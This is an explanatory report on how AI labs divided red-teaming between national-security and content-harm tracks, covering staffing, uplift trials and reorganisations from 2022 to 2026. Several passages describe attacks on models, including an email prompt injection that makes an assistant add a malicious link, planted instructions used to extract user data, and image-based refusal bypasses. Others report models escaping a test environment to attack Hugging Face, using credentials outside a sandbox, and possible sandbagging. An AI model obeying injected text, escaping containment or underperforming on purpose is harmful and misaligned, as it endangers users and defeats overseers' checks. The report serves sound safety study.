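# The split between national-security and content-harm red-teaming at AI labs

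## Two kinds of red-teaming and their common origin

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, red-team a model before they release it and often afterwards. Since 2023, several labs have done this on two tracks. The national-security track tests for severe misuse and loss of control: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and autonomous action by the model itself. The content-harm track tests for harmful replies to ordinary or abusive users, such as hate speech, biased answers, sexual content and advice on self-harm. Testers on this track judge replies mainly against the lab's usage policy, the published rules on how people may use its products.

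It is unclear whether this division improved the testing. It may have put answers about weapons in front of people who can judge them, but it may also have left no one testing for some harms.

Anthropic's post *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) names the two tracks separately. Under "Trust & Safety" it describes Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which outside specialists probe topics that the usage policy covers. These partners include Thorn, which works on child safety, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which works on election integrity. Under "National security" it describes frontier threats red-teaming, which covers CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomous AI and has its own outside experts.

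### What each kind of test looks like

In one content-harm test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The fault is in the reply itself, so a tester can see it by reading the reply, without a control group. Such judgments over many prompts give a violation rate, the share of test prompts that produce a reply that breaks policy. OpenAI built automated counts of this kind for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and used both human readers and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to mark the replies.

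A test on the national-security track usually has to answer a different question, because a correct paragraph about microbiology may add nothing to what a library already offers. What matters there is uplift: how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with the model than with other means, such as a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio,

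$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

where the people without the model still have web search and other common tools. Since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, the researchers recommend safe stand-in tasks. Suppose the task is to find the mistakes in an ordinary laboratory protocol. If 20 per cent of novices manage it with a search engine and 50 per cent manage it with the model, U is 2.5. A rise from 2 to 5 per cent gives the same 2.5, so the ratio says little without the baseline beside it. Where nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether.

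The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a real test of this kind on a later model. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with help from one of three sources: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer without refusing. The research version matters because a test of the released model alone cannot separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account enforcement that stop or catch harmful use, and they include the model's refusals.

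*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Researchers who study workplace productivity also use the word, without implying any danger. Here it has the narrower sense of help with causing harm.

### One exercise, 2022 to 2023

The term "red-teaming" is far older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The paper then follows it through American Cold War simulations to the teams that the US National Security Agency set up in the 1980s to attack classified computer systems. In all these settings, red-teaming was a way of challenging a plan, whatever the plan's subject.

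The early work on language models was similarly unspecialised. In 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks from them for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The researchers asked the testers to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversations on topics of their choice, within their own tolerance for unpleasant material. At each turn, testers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They used the choices between replies to train a model that scored how harmless a reply was, and used those scores to build safeguards.

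Testers could attack anything they chose. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 transcripts, and the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse came up less often. "Other" was also common, so Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive. Anthropic noted in a short memo on the study that testers judged their attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving digital piracy.

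Two of the study's limits bear directly on the later split. First, when some testers asked for bomb-making instructions or a recipe for methamphetamine, the researchers could not tell how dangerous the answers were, because judging them takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry that the crowdworkers may not have had. As one remedy, the paper suggests bringing in outside organisations that specialise in such fields. Second, the researchers saw no attack that asked for malicious code, even though the models had learned partly from computer code. Four-fifths of the attacks also came from about 50 people, so the range of harms in the data depends heavily on the habits of a small group. Even when no specialist knowledge was needed, the reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on a statistical scale where 1 is perfect.

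OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 had the expertise that the crowdworkers lacked, but it still examined content harms and national-security risks in a single exercise. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. Their fields included fairness, disinformation, industry trust and safety, law, healthcare, chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI reported the results in a system card, the document that a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results (some labs say "model card"). The GPT-4 card has a single list of twelve risks, which includes harmful content, biased treatment of groups and the proliferation of weapons. The list also includes overreliance, meaning that users trust the model too much, which involves neither weapons nor forbidden text. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that the categories overlap and that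 drawing lines between bias, misinformation and harmful content "can narrow the problem".

The weapons part of that joint exercise included an early, rough measure of uplift. Red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the testers chose the questions themselves and OpenAI does not describe separate groups. OpenAI also acknowledged that its recruiting was biased. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the way OpenAI found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already considering.

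At the end of 2023, official documents still treated red-teaming as a single activity. The US executive order on AI that year included both discriminatory outputs and misuse of the system in its definition of red-teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order at length. The voluntary commitments that several labs made to the White House in the summer of 2023 also covered both kinds of risk. Labs began to set up separate teams that same year.

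### Four things that "split" can mean

When people say a lab has split its red-teaming, they may mean any of four arrangements, and we can often learn little about the others from evidence about one.

The most visible split is in staffing, with different people, managers and outside partners for the two kinds of testing. The two groups can still use the same methods. In 2024, Anthropic described one procedure for both its frontier-threats work and its election-integrity tests: experts probe the model by hand, settle on the prompts that draw out the harm, and then have a language model write hundreds or thousands of variations.

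The two kinds of red-teaming can use different methods even when they share staff, or at least a list of topics. Ahmad and colleagues give a single table of areas an outside red team might cover, from bias and self-harm to CBRN and a model's ability to copy itself. On violence and self-harm, testers check whether the model refuses, while on CBRN they check where it changes the risk, in speed, accuracy, cost or the expertise a person needs. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that most red-teaming in practice tests only for refusal, since it stops as soon as harmful text appears and seldom checks what a determined person could have done with a search engine. If they are right, some testing on the national-security track still uses content-harm methods.

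A lab may also apply different decision rules to the two kinds of results. Many labs have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's CBRN threshold, which is met when a model gives a non-expert enough help, beyond public research and tools, to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The review objects that the company never says how much help counts as "material uplift", so even a formal threshold leaves room for judgment. Ahmad and colleagues describe a more ordinary routine for content findings. Staff check whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the model's reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model.

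Finally, a lab can publish a good deal about content harms but very little about national-security harms, even when a single team tests for both. Anthropic released the attacks from its 2022 red-teaming as a public dataset, including the offensive language, after filtering out possible personal information. Few people would want a lab to release prompts that elicit working instructions for making a pathogen, and Ahmad and colleagues list such information hazards among the risks of red-teaming.

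GPT-4 in early 2023 shows that some of the four can be present without the others. OpenAI had one expert exercise and one system card, but it already used two methods, expert probing and automated counts of policy violations. It also had an outside body, the Alignment Research Center, test for autonomous replication.

### Two hypotheses

The favourable view, or specialisation hypothesis, predicts that each track finds more within its own field than a general team would with the same time and model access. Biologists should catch dangerous answers that others miss and dismiss alarming but useless ones. People who work on child safety or extremism should do the same in their fields.

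The 2022 study gives this view some support, since its testers and researchers could not grade answers about explosives. But that is evidence for using experts, who don't have to work in separate teams. The GPT-4 red team had specialists in biological risk and in fairness working on the same exercise. The split itself deserves credit only if the same specialists would do better in separate teams than in a joint one, perhaps because they would have longer to build their methods or could handle secret material.

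The gap hypothesis is that the split between the two tracks left some harms uncovered, either because neither track listed them or because each left them to the other. If so, failures after release should be concentrated among these harms, and harms that one track clearly listed should cause proportionately fewer problems. Failures spread across both lists, with no excess among the uncovered harms, would count against the hypothesis.

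A cluster between the lists would still not prove that the split caused it, because a single team with a short list would also miss whatever the list omits. Majumdar and colleagues offer another explanation, that AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects harms that emerge from how models, users and their surroundings interact. A joint team with that habit would miss those harms just as two separate teams would. Evidence for the gap hypothesis would have to come from cases in which the division of labour caused a problem to be missed, for instance because each team assumed that the other was covering it.

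Separate teams also do not necessarily leave a gap in testing. OpenAI already had a separate preparedness team in 2024 when outside red teamers, doing open-ended testing of GPT-4o's speech feature, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being told to. Ahmad and colleagues describe the fault as partly a risk of fraud and impersonation and partly a failure of the product to do what users want.

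The two hypotheses are compatible. A lab could become better at finding weapons risks and worse at noticing harms that fall between weapons and usage policy, and the net effect would depend on how serious the missed harms were. Nobody has observed a lab with and without the split under otherwise equal conditions. Models became far more capable and gained more users in the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of the split. Comparing labs is hardly more reliable because, as Anthropic pointed out in 2024, developers use different techniques for the same threat and apply even the same technique differently.

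## How the labs divided the work, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic in 2024 came closest to a simple split, in which safety researchers kept national-security testing and the people who run the products took over content harms. OpenAI ended up with both kinds of testing in one safety organisation, and at Microsoft a single red team looked for both content harms and attacks on the product itself.

### OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

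Until mid-2023, a trust-and-safety team under Dave Willner handled content harms at OpenAI. The team worked to keep the company's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content, according to Woo and Palazzolo (2024) in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*. Willner left that July, and OpenAI put the team under its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, while it looked for a successor.

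In October 2023, while that post was still vacant, OpenAI announced Preparedness, a new team for catastrophic risks led by Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. The team was assigned cybersecurity, CBRN threats, "individualized persuasion", and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself and adjusting to new conditions without human help). It was to do its own capability assessments, evaluations and internal red-teaming. OpenAI presented its new policy for severe risks as an addition to its existing safety work.

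Persuasion is the odd item on that list because the trust-and-safety team already handled disinformation. Preparedness ran a public contest for ideas about overlooked dangers, with a prize of $25,000 in OpenAI model credits for each of the ten best entries. Roughly 70 per cent of entrants stressed persuasion, and the dangers they described included online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. The winning entries included ways of picking targets for blackmail and scams, and of tampering with a patient's medical dosage. Several of these dangers could also have gone to the trust-and-safety team, so the two teams' responsibilities overlapped from the start.

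By the end of 2023 the older team was apparently gone. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had given up looking for Willner's successor and was replacing the division with three teams, called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of models, including protecting users' privacy and preventing false information, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Superalignment would work on aligning AI systems more intelligent than people. The descriptions of the teams come from OpenAI, but the claim that they replaced trust and safety rests on The Information's reporting. Woo and Palazzolo, writing for the same site in January 2024, wrote cautiously that the company "appears to have quietly abandoned" the search.

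If the reporting is right, OpenAI assigned content harms to a safety team, Safety Systems, though that team worked mainly on products already in use. OpenAI divided work among its three teams by how far off the systems were at least as much as by subject. Safety Systems handled current products, Preparedness handled the most capable models now and in the near future, and Superalignment handled systems that did not exist yet.

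Preparedness later became part of Safety Systems, which put both tracks under one executive. The move had happened by December 2025, when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness who would sit within Safety Systems and work across research, policy and product teams (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It may have happened much earlier. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke took over Safety Systems in 2024 and that his work covered preparedness evaluations as well as model alignment.

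Preparedness had also taken on a lot of product work, the same work a content-moderation department does daily but applied to weapons and hacking. In a job advertisement for a *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, online in June 2026, OpenAI wanted someone to check its biological and cyber risk classifiers and find out where they blocked harmless requests or let harmful ones through. The new employee would also study customers' complaints and usage for signs that attackers were changing their behaviour. OpenAI listed experience in trust and safety as helpful but not required.

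It is hard to say how many people worked on each track. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups he named: safety systems (which he said worked on guardrails and evaluations), preparedness, alignment, model policy, and others that focus on investigations. The model policy group writes the model spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Kolter named preparedness next to safety systems, while the job advertisement places it inside safety systems. Both can be correct if he was listing kinds of work and the advertisement gives the reporting line. His list suggests that OpenAI spread the content-harm track over several groups, with different people writing the rules, building the guardrails and investigating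 abuse.

Preparedness changed heads often. OpenAI moved Mądry to another research role in July 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. According to Fortune (2025), the new job concerned AI reasoning, with safety as a related part. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 to join a healthcare team as what he called an intern. When Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, asked about the LinkedIn announcement of his move, an OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities, others on evaluations and others on safety mitigations. The company had also put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. It is unclear whether this included decisions about content harms.

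OpenAI was advertising for a new head in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If nobody held the post in between, it was empty for most of a year. The specialisation hypothesis depends partly on separate teams having time to develop their methods. Having three heads in under three years cannot have helped the team do this, although the testers may have stayed.

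The spokesperson's 2025 answer also describes a different division of the work. In 2023 a single team was to follow each severe risk from the first assessment through to protection. By April 2025 different teams handled different stages, each covering all the severe risks. The 2026 job advertisement again describes one Preparedness team that connects assessment, red-teaming and mitigation. Either OpenAI reversed the change or its staff use "team" loosely.

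### The 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research. Heidecke left, and Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, with all the safety teams reporting to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, WIRED reported, citing a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In the memo, Chen pointed to faster training and much shorter release cycles. He added in a statement to WIRED that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

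The merger put both tracks together under a research executive, rather than handing content harms to product staff. By Stan's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The company still had a head of preparedness at that point.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied disbanding it. According to summaries of the report by TNW and Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cyber, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock-market listing. TNW added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The news attracted attention because only weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment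 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Calcalistech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. OpenAI sent the same statement to Engadget and to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, which printed it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

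Engadget changed its headline, apologised for its inaccurate information and wrote that it "understands" the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. TNW printed the denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

TNW, Engadget and Calcalistech were all repeating the Financial Times, so their articles aren't further evidence for its report. Engadget's correction names no source except OpenAI's reply, so it doesn't independently confirm the denial. That leaves the Financial Times's report against OpenAI's denial. Brockman's remark is consistent with both, since he could have been defending the July merger or a later change to Preparedness.

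The two accounts mostly agree on the actual arrangement. In both, separate people lead the work on cyber and on biology. OpenAI names self-improvement as a third area, which fits TNW's report that Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW and Engadget both report that Scandinaro no longer heads preparedness, and OpenAI's statement mentions no successor.

It is unclear whether the people under these leads still form a team. The Financial Times places the leads in existing teams, while OpenAI places them under the head of safety. Both would be true if the existing teams belonged to Safety Systems. The structure was similarly unclear in 2025, when OpenAI said in April that several teams shared the preparedness work but was recruiting someone to lead it by the end of the year. TNW's original article puts the new leads "inside the teams shipping the product". That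 would be a move towards product operations, this time for the national-security track, but it is hard to reconcile with the leads all reporting to Jain.

On either account, the division of responsibility changed. Before the change, one person below the head of safety was responsible for all the severe risks. Afterwards, the lowest-ranking person known to be responsible for all of them is Jain, who as head of Safety Systems also oversees the company's guardrails for ordinary use. This brings the two tracks closer together at the top but divides the national-security track among three leads. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was both a cyberattack and autonomous action by models, so it would concern at least two of them. OpenAI named no leader for persuasion, one of the four subjects Preparedness started with. Someone at the company may well still test for it, but OpenAI did not indicate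 who in its statement.

OpenAI kept its rule for severe risks after the reorganisation. In a policy statement online in September 2026, it wrote that its preparedness framework still requires it to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It had slowed its next model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, when, according to the Financial Times, the team no longer existed. TNW counts this in OpenAI's favour, since someone in the company could still hold back a model. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and former Preparedness staff may have done the tests behind it.

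The Safety Advisory Group also appears to have still existed in October 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to the group and other bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

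### Anthropic's research team and its Trust & Safety team

Anthropic separated the two tracks earlier and more openly. In July 2023, five days after joining the White House voluntary commitments, it announced a red-teaming programme for national-security risks, which went beyond its earlier crowdworker study. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) says the company set up the programme because testing in fields such as biosecurity takes a lot of time and specialist knowledge.

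The programme began with a trial in biology. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with Anthropic's model, trying to get information that would help someone design or obtain a biological weapon. They used a secure interface without the trust-and-safety monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applied to its public products. In most areas the model rarely gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, but in some it did so more often, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged the extra danger "likely small today" but growing fast, and thought serious risks could arrive within two to three years. It kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot check that judgment.

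Anthropic then recruited a team for this work, looking for technical researchers who would experiment with future capabilities and build tests that others could repeat. It expected the same approach to be useful later for slower-moving risks, such as deception by models. This part of Anthropic's history fits the simple account of the split well, because a research group, with outside scientists, took charge of severe risks.

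The safeguards were less separate than the testing. The biology trial led Anthropic to change how it trained its models and to add classifiers that make it harder to collect the many pieces of information a weapon requires. Anthropic used both measures in its public model. Training and classifiers are also the usual remedies for hate speech and self-harm advice. A lab can therefore have two teams looking for problems and fix what they find with the same tools, perhaps in the same training run.

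By June 2024 the content-harm track had its own team. In the post that names both kinds of testing, Anthropic reports that its Trust & Safety team red-teamed Claude 3 before release for risks in images and text. Claude 3 could take in images, which created a new risk that it might help with fraud, threats to child safety or violent extremism. Outside testers checked how well the model refused harmful requests. On the national-security track, outside experts sometimes tested the public version of Claude and sometimes a non-commercial version with different safeguards.

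Anthropic does not say in the post whether Trust & Safety belonged to its product side or to research. So even here we can confirm only half of the simple account, that Anthropic had one team for usage-policy harms and another for frontier threats.

The post lists seven methods Anthropic used for red-teaming, and the two tracks are only two of them. A third was testing across languages and cultures, which Anthropic did with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Anthropic conceded that most of its red-teaming took place in English and from the viewpoint of people in the United States. The list also includes open-ended testing by crowdworkers and by the public, for example at a 2023 event where thousands of people attacked models from Anthropic and other labs.

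Open-ended methods could catch harms that appear on neither team's list, but the examples in the post date from 2022 and 2023, before Claude 3. The company therefore knew how to search outside the two lists, but we can't infer that it did so before each later release.

The two tracks also had different standards. Alongside its usage policy, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy for severe risks, which set conditions for continuing to develop more capable models. In the same post, Anthropic urged governments to encourage other labs to tie their red-teaming to similar commitments.

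### Microsoft's single team

Microsoft is the main comparison because it assigned new kinds of harm to an existing team. It officially set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool older machine-learning systems. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security. Content harms took up more of its operations as Microsoft began releasing products that used language models, starting with Bing Chat in February 2023. By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

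For every finding, the team records the system tested, the person the testers imitated, the techniques they used, the weakness that let them succeed and the impact. The person may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The impact may concern security, such as stolen data, or what Microsoft calls safety, such as hate speech, content about self-harm or child abuse material. When planning an operation, the testers start from impacts that could occur in the real world, given what the system can do and where people use it. Then they work backwards to how someone might cause them.

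Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant cannot reliably tell its orders from the text it is reading, so it adds a malicious link to the summary. When the user clicks it, the link steals data or installs malware on their computer. A reviewer who checked the summary only for offensive language would find nothing wrong.

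In one real multi-stage operation, the testers first wrote prompts in languages for which the model had little training data, and so learned which internal functions the system had. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and used it to extract private user data. Another operation examined a content problem. A model that could read images usually refused plain-text requests for illegal material, but often complied when the testers laid the same request over a picture. The two operations had different impacts, but both depended on getting instructions past the model's defences.

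Microsoft's general team tested for fraud as part of its ordinary work, though no ready-made test fitted the case. The testers wanted to know whether a leading language model could persuade people to do risky things. They wrote a prompt that told the model no one would be harmed and explained techniques of persuasion. They then connected the model to software that turned its text into speech and a listener's speech into text, which produced an automated telephone scammer. At OpenAI, persuasion was on the first list for Preparedness, and scams were among the ideas that won the Preparedness contest. Microsoft's scammer was only a demonstration, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figures for how many people such a system would deceive.

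The comparison with the other labs has a serious weakness, because Microsoft did not combine the same two tracks that OpenAI and Anthropic separated. "Security" in Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly means attacks on a Microsoft product, and does not include help with attacking other people, let alone with building a weapon. CBRN weapons come up only briefly, in advice that a small model with rudimentary knowledge may not need testing for them. So the Microsoft team is good evidence that one group can handle content harms and software security together. Its 80 operations provide little evidence about whether such a group would also run a sound uplift test with novices and biologists.

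Bullwinkel and colleagues are also reporting on a joint team that they run, using examples they chose. Their confidence in the arrangement may be justified, but they do not compare the joint team with separate ones or count the problems it missed.

Microsoft divides the work by stage rather than by type of harm. The AI Red Team defines categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, then looks for failures. Product teams develop the fixes for both national-security and content-harm problems. This risks a missed handover, since the people who understand an attack must rely on others to stop it. OpenAI's job advertisement describes the reverse, a team that handles both testing and mitigation for severe risks and leaves other subjects to other groups.

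### The labs compared

Whether a lab splits the work depends on which of the four meanings of "split" is used. OpenAI, for example, has had separate rules for severe risks since 2023, but its staffing has changed repeatedly. For Google, Meta and xAI, "not examined" means that this report did not look for the answer in the lab's documents, which may well contain it.

| Lab | Staff | Methods | Decision rules | Publication |
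|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate Preparedness team from October 2023, within Safety Systems by December 2025. Since mid-2026, separate leads for cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement; whether they still form a team is in dispute | Different: uplift trials for biology, violation rates for content | Different: preparedness framework for severe risks, policy review for content | Joint for GPT-4 in 2023, in one system card |
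| Anthropic | Separate in 2024: a research team for frontier threats, Trust & Safety for usage-policy harms. 2025–26 not examined | Partly shared: expert probing, then automated variations | Different: Responsible Scaling Policy for severe risks, usage policy for content | Different: attacks from 2022 public, details of the 2023 biology tests secret |
| Microsoft | One team in October 2024, for content harms and product security | Shared scheme for both | Product teams develop the fixes for both. Rules for weapons risks not examined | Joint, in one paper on both kinds of finding |
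| Google | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Meta | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| xAI | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

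## How each kind of test is run and what its result decides

A test for weapons risks, whichever team runs it, begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what steps they would take, and what they would need from an AI model at each step. Anthropic wrote the threat model for its 2023 biology exercise with specialists who had decades of experience. They worked out which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to get it right. A single alarming paragraph counted for little, because an attacker usually has to combine many correct pieces of information.

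Anthropic estimated that subject specialists and language-model experts need more than 100 hours of joint work to test a single field properly. A biologist may first have to learn how to question a model and get around its refusals. The exercise also gave Anthropic quantitative tests of the model's biological knowledge. But Anthropic reported no measured comparison between the model and the internet, and listed this among the experiments it still wanted to run. Its view that the added danger was still small was therefore based on expert opinion, without a control group.

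### A weapons test in 2026

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that Anthropic had wanted. The researchers, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested an unreleased model in all four CBRN fields. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the imagined attacker was one person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. For the nuclear scenario, it was a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain material and get it across a border. Each participant received a fixed weapon and target and about a page on the attacker's life and motives, then wrote a plan covering everything from getting materials to avoiding arrest.

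The participants had to know a little science but not much. In biology, for example, they needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have finished a degree in the field. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 participants. Some of the 67 expert judges were scientists or weapons specialists, who marked the technical content. Others had backgrounds in terrorism research, intelligence or policing, and marked whether the attacker could carry out the plan without getting caught. Each plan received four to six sets of marks, from judges who did not know whether its author had used the model.

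One group wrote plans with a search engine and another wrote them with the model. A third group used only the search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second. This let Gupta and colleagues measure both what the model adds for someone starting from nothing and what it adds to an existing plan. In at least one field, the two measures moved significantly in opposite directions. The measure for revised plans is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may come from having more time.

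A test of ability also needs a model that will answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Anthropic gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But removing the safeguards may not be enough. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early versions that have not gone through the later stages of training are harder to use and may not show everything the model can do.

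A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check Claude Opus 4.6 for this, Anthropic had another Claude model search 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, according to a system card passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic called this check "lightweight". It would probably miss any fault the two models share.

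Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan or its estimated chance of success, scores had to be at least a tenth of the scale higher with the model than without it. The difference also had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

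Only the radiological field met this standard. Yet the judges rated the model's instruction as at least equal to that of a teacher with a PhD in 69 per cent of the chemical plans, 68 per cent of the radiological, 26 per cent of the nuclear and 19 per cent of the biological. Someone who read only the model's answers would have thought chemistry and radiology equally worrying, but the comparison with a search engine showed a difference between them. This is good evidence that a weapons test needs a control group as well as expert readers.

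The negative results are less informative. Each group had between 35 and 49 people, and the rule was strict, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, including in biology, where it found "no material uplift". Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of success are the judges' estimates.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data aimed at the weaknesses and updating its content-moderation system. When it ran the test again, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The repeat test measured the model together with its new safeguards, so it does not show that the model had lost the underlying knowledge.

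Tests of hacking and autonomous action often need no human participants, because the concern is what the model does by itself. In one Anthropic test, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The 3.1 per cent is the share of trials with bad behaviour, like a violation rate, although the subject belongs to the national-security track. The rate in real use may be higher, because Mythos 5.2's output more often expressed suspicion that it was in a test than the output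 of other recent Claude models did.

### From a measurement to a threshold

The labs state their capability thresholds mostly in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, High capability triggers tighter security and, if the model is released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability and gave no details of the tests.

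The choice of which fields to test also matters. In 2025, OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for several subjects, including nuclear and radiological risks. Gupta and colleagues later confirmed uplift in only one field, radiology. Their result shows that a lab cannot safely assume the largest uplift will appear in the fields it already tracks. It does not show that OpenAI missed a danger in its own model, because they tested a different one.

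Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capability if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capability if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 using expert red-teaming, two uplift trials, and separate automated tests for each threshold. In the virology trial, participants made 4.3 critical errors on average with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card. This difference shows improvement from one model to the next, not uplift over a search engine.

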